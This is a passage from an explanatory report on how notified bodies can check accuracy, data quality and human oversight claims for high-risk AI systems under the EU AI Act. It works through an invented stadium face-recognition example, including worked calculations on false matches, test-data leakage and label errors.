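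If they are right, a provider could follow the recommended method, choose a low threshold, and still benefit from a presumption that its accuracy is appropriate. The legal requirement would still apply, so an authority could challenge the threshold, but it would have to make the case. The Commission could prevent this by citing the standard with a restriction. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A test method can be reproducible with the threshold left open, but an open threshold seems harder to reconcile with the rule against arbitrary choices. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in their technical requirements.

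Another route is Article 15(2) of the Act, which directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies for accuracy and robustness. A benchmark here would be a shared set of test cases or tasks on which an assessor could compare vendors' results. As of April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks. The provision is about how to measure the appropriate level, so even a finished benchmark might not include a pass mark.

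### The dispute over who writes the standards

Supporters of procedural standards point to the variety of systems that the Act covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as applicable in every sector, which would be impossible if it contained error rates. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation and took part in the drafting, also welcomed EN 18286 for turning legal requirements into processes that outsiders can verify, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission says that writing standards requires technical and industrial expertise, and that companies are the standards' main users.

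Critics object that private committees are deciding public questions. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI committee and that the public cannot find out whom its experts work for. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents. It relied on *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the court found an overriding public interest in access to them.

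The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, but a headcount does not measure influence, and the Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access does not extend to drafts and minutes. This may be legally correct, but it means the public gains its strongest right to see a standard after the committee has made its choices. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry before then, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object afterwards.

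The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which was announced two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She nevertheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that shapes how EU law works in practice. Her decision encourages the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and it includes a series of suggestions. The request for more transparency is also the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The finding concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that the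 committees are balanced or that their standards are good.

More openness in the committees would help with accuracy thresholds only if the committees were setting them. If prEN 18229-2 leaves the threshold to providers, individual companies will decide instead, and they are even less open than a private committee. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, makes a similar complaint about the draft standard on bias, arguing that weak transparency and oversight leave companies with considerable power. Common specifications would let the Commission set minimum levels itself, including for particular uses. In February 2026 it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. The Commission has also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation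 on standard-setting, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

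## What does a notified body examine, and in what order?

There is no official minimum for accuracy, so a notified body has to start from the provider's own threshold and evidence. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, it first audits the provider's quality management system, then examines the technical documentation of the system for sale, next decides whether to issue a certificate, and later conducts surveillance audits. No provider has had to go through this yet, so nobody knows how strict notified bodies will be.

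An invented face recognition product can illustrate the steps, provided it is high-risk under the EU AI Act. One example is a system that searches footage from a stadium's ceiling cameras after an incident and compares faces with a database to identify offenders. The Act's *Annex III* exempts biometric verification, which only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a page of examples, also treats a camera that checks for banned fans at a stadium entrance as outside the high-risk category, because visitors actively step in front of it.

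Suppose a small company sells a system of this last kind to stadium operators. An operator submits a face from the footage, and the system either names someone in the database or reports no match. According to the instructions for use, the system names the right person in 94% of searches for people who are in the database, and wrongly names somebody in 0.1% of searches for people who are not. No harmonised standard covers such systems, so the company needs a notified body. It may choose which one, though there could be few to choose from at first. In 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first organisation authorised to assess biometric systems under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The article also uses the word "accredited", but accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body.

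### The application and the quality management system

The company's application contains the documentation of its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems covered by it, and the technical documentation for each of them. The company must describe how it keeps the quality management system adequate and effective. It must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder to try several assessors and keep the most lenient assessment.

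The notified body then decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17. The assessor might, for example, read a procedure requiring engineers to fix the decision threshold before they open the test set. A careful assessor would then interview the engineers and ask for records from an earlier project. If the records match the procedure, the assessor can conclude that the company has a sensible rule and followed it on the occasions checked, but not how accurately the system recognises faces.

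A small company may have less to show at this stage. Article 17 lets providers scale the quality management system to the size of their organisation, as long as they keep the rigour needed for compliance. In 2026 the European Union also decided that small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet some elements of the system in a simplified way. The Commission is to give the details in guidelines.

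CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report based on a late draft of the Act, gives the usual reason for auditing the organisation even though the buyer cares about the product. Nobody can test software on every possible input, so the assessor has to look at how the company develops and monitors it. Notified bodies reasoned this way under the old medical-device directives and expected software makers to have a full quality system. Current medical-device law permits other routes, but according to the report, no software maker is known to use them.

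The argument is strong for rare faults, which a test can easily miss. It is weaker for average accuracy, because a tester can estimate the share of people the system recognises from a few thousand representative searches.

### Checking the technical documentation

The company files a second application for the particular system it wants to sell. Under Annex VII, it applies to "a notified body of their choice", which seems to allow a different assessor from the one that audited the quality management system. Using two assessors would make it harder to compare the company's procedures with what its engineers did for this product.

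The assessor can start by checking that the file contains everything on Annex IV's list. A missing test report is easy to spot. But the list leaves out items such as the decision threshold and the statistical uncertainty, so the assessor has to ask for those separately. If a smaller company uses the simplified form, the completeness check shows only that the company filled in the form.

Next, the assessor can compare the documents with one another. In the stadium company's file, that might turn up several mismatches:

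- The test report covers version 3.1, and the company is selling version 3.2.
- The engineers tested at a threshold of 0.80, but the product ships with a threshold of 0.70.
- The test subjects were office staff who walked past a camera at three metres. The intended purpose is to identify people in a crowd at forty metres.
- The test database held 500 faces, while the instructions allow up to 50,000.

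The last mismatch may look minor, but it could ruin the 0.1% figure. Each search compares the submitted face with every face in the database, so a larger database creates more chances for a false match. Let f be the chance that a single comparison between two different people gives a false match, and N the number of faces in the database. If the comparisons are independent, then:

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

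A false match rate of 0.1% with 500 faces implies that f is about two in a million. With 50,000 faces, the same f gives a false match in about 9.5% of searches. This is a rough estimate because real comparisons are not fully independent, but it is enough for the assessor to reject the 0.1% as evidence about a database of 50,000 without running the system.

### Tracing a figure to its records

Consistent documents can all repeat the same mistake, so the assessor also needs to trace important figures back to stored records. Suppose the test report gives the 94% as 1,880 correct answers in 2,000 searches. The assessor can ask for the log of those searches and recount the correct answers. For a random sample of entries, the assessor can also look up the original image, the label with the person's identity, and the software version that ran the search. If the log includes the software's checksum,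 a short code computed from a file's contents, and it matches the checksum of the product for sale, the tested software and the product are almost certainly identical.

If 60 randomly chosen entries are all correct, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the log's entries are wrong. A log with 5% wrong entries would pass this check 4.6% of the time (0.95^60).

That check can't detect deleted searches, because it starts from the searches that the company kept. If the engineers really ran 2,100 searches and deleted 100 failures, the true figure would be 1,880 out of 2,100, or 89.5%, yet every remaining entry would be genuine. To catch this, the assessor has to start from the original footage and check that each search appears in the log. A random sample of 60 from the 2,100 original images would include at least one of the missing searches about 95% of the time. This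 only works if the company has kept the footage and a reliable record of what it collected. Otherwise, the assessor may be unable to verify an accuracy figure even if it is right.

### What a document proves

A written procedure proves that the procedure exists. Whether staff followed it is a separate question, and whether it achieved anything is another. Each needs its own evidence:

| Document in the file | Evidence that staff followed it | Evidence that it worked |
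|---|---|---|
| A rule that engineers fix the threshold before testing | A dated record of the threshold, older than the first test run | Similar accuracy at that threshold on new footage |
| An instruction that two people confirm each identity label | Two names against each label | Few wrong labels when somebody rechecks a sample |
| A plan to review errors from stadiums every month | Error reports and minutes for each month | Fewer errors of the same kind after corrections |

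The evidence in the middle column consists of documents too, and employees can backdate a record or sign for a check they never made. Records are harder to fake if a computer creates them automatically and they are protected against later changes. The monitoring plan can have no such evidence before the first certificate because the product is not yet on sale, so the assessor can judge only whether the plan looks workable.

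*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the Act into a detailed checklist, which shows how much of an assessment could rest on documents. It divides the law into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 verification activities. Seven of the requirements follow ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote before the Act. The paper adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Its methods come mainly from international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and scientific papers.

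They sort each activity by what it examines (data, model, processes or final product) and by type. A "control" checks an organisational measure or safeguard, such as whether a person can override the system. A "test" empirically evaluates how the system behaves. Their tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests, but in several of the tests the assessor only checks whether somebody else has done the testing. Under "red teaming", for instance, the assessor examines whether the provider looks for weaknesses by attacking its own system.

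The sub-requirement on accuracy and uncertainty has only one activity, reviewing the model's calibration. A system is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the matches it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful to the person reading the scores, but it is different from accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 skin lesions with 20 melanomas, a program that gave every lesion a 0.2% chance of being melanoma would be perfectly calibrated but would not help find the cancers.

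In another activity, the assessor looks for performance evidence that can be traced to the system's requirements, risks and intended purpose. This is closer to what a buyer needs, but it doesn't specify which error rate to measure or what result to accept. An assessor could complete all 66 activities and still not know whether the stadium system's 94% figure is right. The mapping is intended as a common structure for others to extend, and accuracy is an obvious place to start.

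They tried it on software that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The resulting table mixes completed work with planned work. For example, engineers had already tested early models under heavy simulated traffic, but the entry on dataset documentation is an instruction to write some. The detection rate is listed as evidence to provide, without a number. An assessor who received such a table from a provider would first have to separate the facts from the plans. The numbering is also inconsistent. A model card, which is a short standard description of a model, is item M4.3 in the mapping but M4.4 in the Scania table. This does no harm there, but in a provider's file the same error could lead an assessor to the wrong record.

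### Access to data, tests and the model

Annex VII gives the notified body ways to go beyond the documents, starting with access to the data. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. The stadium company's assessor could then look at the test images instead of a description, and would see at once that they show office staff. How much more an assessor can learn depends on the methods used to check the data.

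The notified body can also require more evidence or tests from the provider. It might tell the provider to repeat its test with 50,000 faces in the database and footage from a real match. This would fill the gap in the file, but the provider's engineers would still choose the images, run the test and report the result. The notified body could specify the test in advance and watch it, which would leave the engineers less room to select images or results.

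If the provider's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". This is the strongest provision in the procedure for checking an accuracy claim, because the result then depends on how well the notified body designs the test and no longer on the provider's honesty. But Annex VII does not define a satisfactory test, so the duty begins only when the notified body decides it is dissatisfied. If the file convinces the notified body, the provider can get its certificate without anyone outside the company having run a search.

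Access to the model comes last. The notified body must need it to assess conformity, must have exhausted all other reasonable means, and must give reasons for its request. It can then examine the trained model and its parameters (the internal settings), subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets. It could use this access to confirm which version the company tested or to investigate why the system fails on certain faces.

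The restriction probably matters less for the accuracy figure than it seems. An assessor can't work out an error rate from the model's parameters and has to run the system on suitable cases and count the mistakes, which is possible without seeing inside the model. But if the system runs on the company's own servers, an outside tester cannot easily tell whether the version that answers the test searches is the one customers will get.

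The provider may not have some of this information. A small company could well build its product around another firm's face-matching model. Article 25 of the Act, as amended in 2026, requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. This rule does not cover free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that used an open-source face-matching model might be unable to tell the assessor whose faces it was trained on. The assessor could still have the finished product tested, but could not trace the training data.

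### The decision and the surveillance audits

If the notified body finds that the system meets the Act's requirements, it issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions on the certificate's validity. Together with its annexes, it must contain all the information relevant to evaluating the system's conformity. Annex VII does not specifically mention accuracy figures, so the notified body has to decide whether to include the 94% figure and, if so, how much detail to give about the test.

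CEN-CENELEC compares the certificate to the one an assessor issues after examining a product's design. In type examination, another common procedure, the assessor can certify a specimen, and others can later compare factory products with it. A design certificate has no such specimen, but for software, the version number and checksum can serve a similar purpose. Without them, a stadium operator cannot tell whether the certificate covers the version on its computers.

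If the system does not meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is unsuitable, Annex VII requires the refusal to explain what was wrong with the data and the provider to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining changes the model, so the provider would also need new test results. A fault that affects only the test data doesn't trigger the retraining rule, so a new test may be enough.

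After approval, the notified body carries out periodic audits to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. The provider must let the auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and the auditors must give the provider a report. They can examine evidence that did not exist before the sale, such as complaints from stadiums and the provider's responses. They may also retest the certified system, but they don't have to. An audit without a test can show that the provider handles reported errors properly, but it cannot reveal errors that no stadium has noticed, and a wrongly identified fan may never find out what the system did. The original accuracy figure may also not hold for later versions of the product.

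### AI in products: the organisation, the system or both

For AI in a lift, a toy or a medical device, the notified body follows the procedures in that product's own law, which often differ from Annex VII. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, the standard EU procedure in which the assessor audits a full quality system and examines the design. Among the product laws the Act relies on, Jacobs and colleagues find module H1 only in those on lifts and cableways, while medical-device law has its own procedures.

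Many of the alternatives cover only half of what Annex VII does. Under module B, the assessor examines the design or a specimen, and under module G, the assessor examines each finished unit. Neither module requires an audit of the quality management system. Under module H, the assessor audits the quality management system but does not examine the design separately.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a notified body needs to examine both the organisation and the system. A single inspection of the product is inconclusive because some AI systems keep learning after sale and others are too opaque for anyone to predict their behaviour. How the company responds to changes in behaviour therefore matters a great deal, and an assessor can establish that only over time. They criticise internal control under the Act for the same reason, since the provider checks its quality management system once and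 no outsider later checks whether it still follows the procedures.

The original Act required notified bodies to examine the AI in a product but did not add an audit of the quality management system. In 2025 the European Commission proposed adding that audit and dropping the requirement to apply Annex VII's rules on documentation, data access, tests and model access. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would have created the opposite weakness, because under module H an assessor could have approved the organisation without testing or inspecting the AI system.

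The European Union did not adopt that version. The final text of Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and also applies points 3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 5 of Annex VII, along with the rule on retraining from point 4.6. The preamble describes the change to this paragraph as a "technical correction", but for Jacobs and colleagues' objection it makes all the difference:

| Does the Act itself add this to a notified body's assessment of a product? | Original Act, 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Adopted text, 2026 |
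|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality management system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annex VII's rules on documentation, data, tests and model access | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the adopted text, a notified body that assesses a diagnostic program has the same access to data as the stadium company's assessor, and the same duty to run its own tests if the manufacturer's are unsatisfactory. Surveillance audits under point 5 also apply. The manufacturer can add the Act's quality management requirements to its existing quality system under product law. The adopted text does not carry over Annex VII's rules on the certificate, so the form of approval still depends on the law covering the product.

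All of these points describe a notified body's work, so they add no outside check for manufacturers that may still assess their own products. The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and quality management, in sectors where a product law already gives equivalent protection. It must specify where by 2 August 2027, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. For a diagnostic program, the assessor might then have to take the accuracy requirement from medical-device law instead of Article 15.

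## How far can an assessor check the quality of the data?

A notified body can demand access to the provider's training, validation and test data. If the test data is flawed, the accuracy figure will be wrong even if the provider counted every answer honestly, so the assessor has to examine the test cases as well as the arithmetic.

Article 10 of the AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative". The provider must avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible" and take account of the people and the setting for which it designed the system. The provider must also look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on those it finds.

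The Commission's original proposal required data to be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large dataset is. With the qualifiers in the adopted text, an assessor can't reject a dataset just because it contains some wrong labels. The assessor has to judge whether it contains more of them than a careful provider would have left in, and Article 10 gives no figure for that.

### Where the data came from

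Provenance records show where each case came from and what people have done to it since. Article 10 covers the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. Buscemi and colleagues turn these requirements into checks on whether the provider logs every transformation, tracks dataset versions and keeps a datasheet describing each dataset's origin and composition.

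With good records, an assessor can trace a test image to a hospital, a camera and a date. That might reveal that all the images came from one hospital, or that someone changed the labels after the first test run.

But genuine records can be incomplete, as with the stadium company's deleted searches, and data can be lost before anyone records it. Suppose a provider collects 1,200 chest X-rays for its test, and a technician deletes 200 blurred ones before anyone logs them. The system is right on 95% of the 1,000 sharp images and would have been right on 70% of the blurred ones. The provider reports 95% accuracy, and every record supports that figure, but accuracy on all 1,200 images would have been 90.8% ((950 + 140) / 1,200).

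To find an unrecorded exclusion like this, an assessor needs a count that the provider does not control, such as the hospital's own list of examinations. Gaps in the serial numbers or a test set with no blurred images are also reasons to ask questions. If the provider did record the exclusion, the assessor can judge whether it was fair. For example, leaving out blurred X-rays is reasonable if the product also rejects them.

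### Overlap between training and test data

A system may do well on cases it has already seen, so the test cases have to be new to it. Researchers call it leakage when test cases, or clues to their answers, get into the development of the system. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test cases also appeared in training, and that the system answers all 200 correctly. It is right on 85% of the other 800, or 680 cases. The reported accuracy is then 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. If s is the share of test cases that leaked, and the system gets all of those right, then:

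Reported error rate = (1 − s) × true error rate

Here a fifth of the cases leaked, so a fifth of the errors disappeared, and the error rate fell from 15% to 12%.

An assessor who has both datasets can quickly find identical files by comparing checksums. Cropped or resized copies have different checksums, but the assessor can look for them by using software to measure how similar the images are and then examining the closest pairs. For the earlier example of 8,000 training X-rays and 2,000 test X-rays, that means 16 million comparisons, which a computer can handle.

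Different images of the same person are harder to detect. If those 10,000 X-rays show 5,000 patients, with two images each, and the developer splits them at random by image, about 80% of the test images will have a partner in the training data. No file appears twice, but the program may have learned to recognise a patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the label it had in training. The developer should have split the images by patient, which an assessor can check using patient numbers unless two hospitals replaced the same patient's name with different codes to protect privacy.

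Leakage can also occur when the training and test sets share no cases or people. Dermatologists might lay a ruler beside lesions they already suspect, so the program learns to look for rulers and scores well on photographs from the same clinics. Or the engineers might run 50 versions of the program on the test set and sell the best one, whose score is probably due in part to luck. An assessor could spot the rulers by looking at the photographs, but would learn about the other 49 versions only if the engineers had logged those runs.

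*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, surveys published research for such errors. It reports leakage in many scientific fields, in some cases with wildly overoptimistic results. The survey covers academic papers and doesn't measure how often commercial products have the same problem. It does show that trained researchers overlook leakage, so an assessor should not accept a provider's assurance that there is none, even if it is sincere. Yet none of the 66 verification activities in Buscemi and colleagues' checklist is a search for overlap between training and test data.

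### Errors in the reference labels

Their checklist does not include relabelling a sample of cases either, although the Act's recitals apply the quality criteria to datasets "including the labels", in the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. For a task with two possible answers, the effect of random label errors is easy to calculate. If a is the system's true accuracy and e is the share of labels that are wrong, then:

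Measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

A system that is truly 95% accurate will score about 92.3% if 3% of the labels are wrong. In 1,000 cases, it loses credit for about 28 correct answers and gains credit for one or two wrong ones.

This formula assumes that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, but the two may be closely related. If the same radiologist labelled the training and test images and tends to overlook small tumours near the collarbone, the system will learn to overlook them too. When both miss a tumour, the test counts the system's answer as correct. The table shows how much this could matter for a system that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases when 30 of the labels are wrong.

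| Where the 30 wrong labels fall | Answers scored as correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on cases the system gets right | 920 | 92.0% |
| At random | about 923 | 92.3% |
| All on cases the system gets wrong | 980 | 98.0% |

A perfect system would score only 97% on these labels, because it would disagree with the 30 wrong ones. A system that scores 98% must have repeated at least ten of the label errors. An assessor who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can therefore identify some scores as higher than a perfect system would get.

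To estimate the label error rate, the assessor can ask experts to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If they relabel 300 cases and find 9 errors, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. If the measured accuracy is 92.3%, the true accuracy could then be anywhere from 93.7% to 97.6%, even if the label errors are random and the test set is large enough that its sampling error is negligible.

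When the condition is rare, a few wrong labels can distort the measured sensitivity far more. Take the earlier example of 10,000 skin lesions with 20 melanomas, and suppose someone has mislabelled ten benign lesions as melanoma, so that one label in 1,000 is wrong. The better program finds 19 of the real melanomas and, at its usual false-alarm rate of 10%, flags one of the ten mislabelled lesions. Its measured sensitivity is 20 out of 30, or 67%, when the true figure is 95%. A random sample of 300 lesions would contain only about one of the 30 labelled as melanoma, so the assessor should have all 30 checked and sample the rest.

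Relabelling works best when there is a more reliable source than the original label, such as a biopsy for a lesion or an identity document for a face. Without one, a disagreement between two experts shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. For software that scores job applicants, there may be no correct answer. Punzi and colleagues have drawn up questions for providers of such software, including how they chose the target labels, how they selected the people who assigned them, whether those people work for the organisation, and whether the process included a variety of perspectives. The answers can help an assessor decide how far to trust the labels, but they do not give an error rate.

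### Groups and settings

Test data can be free of leakage and label errors and still describe the wrong people or places. The assessor's first step is to compare the test set with the intended purpose. Suppose that the company with the stadium face recognition system has repeated its test on footage from real matches and again got 1,880 of 2,000 searches right, or 94%. In daylight, it was right in 1,728 of 1,800 searches (96%), and under floodlights in 152 of 200 (76%). At a stadium where 70% of incidents happen under floodlights, the expected figure is much lower:

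0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 76% = 82%

An assessor can make this adjustment for any characteristic that the provider recorded for each case, although the result is uncertain if a group is small. If a group or setting is missing from the test, the assessor cannot adjust for it. For example, a provider that tested only in daylight has no evidence of how the system performs under floodlights. The assessor can then ask for a new test or a narrower intended purpose.

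Article 10 complicates this check by letting providers meet the quality criteria through a combination of datasets. Under a literal reading, a provider could argue that its datasets are representative as a whole because the training data includes plenty of night matches. Training on those matches might help the system work at night, but it would not show whether the system does. For an accuracy claim, the test set has to cover the intended conditions by itself.

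Buscemi and colleagues include one check for representation gaps and another for sampling that produces "balanced representation". A balanced test set is different from a representative one. If half the test searches use floodlit footage, the provider gets a better estimate of accuracy at night, but the overall figure will not apply to a stadium that plays mostly in the afternoon. The assessor should ask for separate day and night figures and the expected mix of the two, because the overall figure can't be adjusted for that stadium without them.

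Groups that nobody recorded are a harder problem. An expert can judge skin type from a photograph later, but nobody can reliably tell an applicant's ethnic origin from a CV. The provider could instead simulate applicants with different profiles, which Punzi and colleagues list as possible evidence about discrimination. For example, it could submit the same CV under different names and see whether the score changes. If it does, the software is responding to something it should ignore. But the test doesn't show whether the software scores real applicants from each group correctly.

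Privacy law can also prevent an assessor from seeing the necessary data. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) let providers use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists the conditions. Two of the conditions were that no other party could have access to the data, and that the provider had to delete it when the bias was corrected or the retention period ended, whichever came first. The ban on access by other parties was hard to reconcile with a notified body's right to full access. The 2026 amendment deleted the paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a(1).

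Under any such rule, an assessor who arrives after the provider has deleted the data can read the bias report but can't repeat the calculation. Providers could reduce the problem by keeping the counts for each group, or by letting the assessor watch the analysis before they delete the data.

### Training data that the provider has never seen

All these checks require the provider to have the data. But many companies build their products on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that another company trained on data it does not share. Punzi and colleagues examine this case for hiring software that uses a third-party model without further training.

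The Act requires the model's developer to give companies that build on it the Annex XII documentation, which contains only high-level information about the model, its development and its data sources. The developer must give the fuller Annex XI file to the AI Office and national authorities on request, but need not give it to a private notified body. A voluntary code of practice includes a standard form for documenting models, but Punzi and colleagues find that it largely follows the same two annexes and does not close this gap. The hiring company can negotiate for more information in its contract, but it usually has less bargaining power than the developer, and it remains legally responsible for the finished system's conformity.

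It is debatable what the company has to prove about that training data. Under Article 10(6), providers whose techniques do not involve training models have to meet the quality criteria only for their test data. A company that sends CVs to someone else's model has trained nothing, so it could rely on this exception. But the system does depend on a trained model, so an assessor might conclude that the full requirements apply and that the company must show that training data it has never seen meets the criteria.

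The assessor has to concentrate on the test set either way. The assessor can still check the labels and the coverage of groups and settings, but not overlap, because only the model's developer can compare the test cases with the training data. If the hiring company tested its software on CVs from a public website, the model may have been trained on all of them. The best remedy is to use unpublished cases that people wrote or collected after the developer finished training the model. The company has to do this again when the developer replaces the model, since the new version may have been trained on more recent data.

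### The draft standards on data and bias

Two draft standards, prEN 18284 on dataset quality and governance and prEN 18283 on bias, are meant to turn Article 10 into procedures. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), prEN 18284 defines metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. That would give assessors a common way to measure these qualities, but the published scope does not mention minimum values.

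Davenport, who leads the working group, outlined both drafts in June 2025. The dataset draft treats labels separately from raw data and includes a part on the "semantic independence of testing data". The phrase suggests that test cases should differ from training cases in content, not just be stored in separate files. If the final standard is clear about this, an assessor could use it to object when X-rays from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets.

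The draft on bias covers algorithms as well as data, which is sensible because inspecting a dataset does not show how the finished system treats people. Napolitano gives the example of Facebook's job adverts. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that the way Facebook delivered these adverts was discriminatory. Both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a large gender gap in who was shown the adverts.

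The draft's scope also leaves providers some discretion. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, says that the standard includes bias unwanted by the provider and deployer "according to their specification". If a provider specifies little about fairness, an assessor may have little to test against. Even then, Article 10 requires the provider to look for unlawful discrimination.

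Both data drafts are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make the main AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The working group then aimed to send the two drafts to the European Commission by 15 June 2026, before the public enquiry. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed both as under development. Napolitano reports that the bias draft opened for public comment in October.

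The quality management standard, EN 18286, gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and the Official Journal cited it eight and a half months later. If the enquiry on the bias standard closes in January 2027 and the steps after it take as long, that standard will be ready about two months before the rules for biometric systems apply.

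Assessors can already use other documents, though following them creates no presumption of compliance. These include a 2024 European technical report on data governance and the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. ETSI, a European standards body that works mainly on telecommunications, has also published 18 metrics for data quality. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that tests of these metrics on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

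## How far can an assessor check human oversight?

Even with flawless test data, an accuracy figure covers only the system, but many high-risk systems advise a person who makes the decision. A radiologist may correct a tumour detector's mistake, accept it, or overrule the detector when it is right. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so an assessor needs to know whether people can reduce those risks.

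### What Article 14 requires

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
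- stop the system safely

The provider can build human oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for assigning oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, so a reviewer who can only approve the output would not satisfy it. The paper points to a similar rule in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a human reviewer who cannot in practice overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Article 14's wording on automation bias is weaker. People must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but someone who is aware of it can still follow bad advice.

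As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate. The stadium operators in the earlier example would have to follow the rule.

### Controls, users and results

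A provider that advertises "effective human oversight" could mean that the controls exist, that trained people can use them, or that their use catches errors. An assessor needs different evidence for each:

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Available before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| The controls exist | Inspection of the product, instructions and training material | Yes |
| Trained people can use them | A trial in which typical users carry out set tasks | Yes, if somebody runs one |
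| Their use catches errors | An experiment with known errors, then a study of outcomes in practice | The experiment, yes; the study, normally not |

An assessor can quickly inspect the oversight controls by pressing the stop button, overriding an answer and checking that the log records both. Inspection can also reveal poor design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An assessor therefore has a good reason to object if accepting an answer takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation.

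Checklists for human oversight rarely require more than inspection. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks, including manual override, supervisory control and tamper-evident logs, and classify them all as controls rather than tests. Three of the seven concern users' consent and preferences, which have little to do with catching errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of possible checklist items. One is whether someone has made the overseer aware of over-reliance, which an assessor could mark as met after reading an attendance list.

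A user trial provides better evidence about people's abilities. Suppose the provider trains 30 radiographers and asks each to stop the system during a simulated fault. If 27 succeed, the estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. The provider could run such a trial in a few days, and a notified body can require one if it finds the file inadequate.

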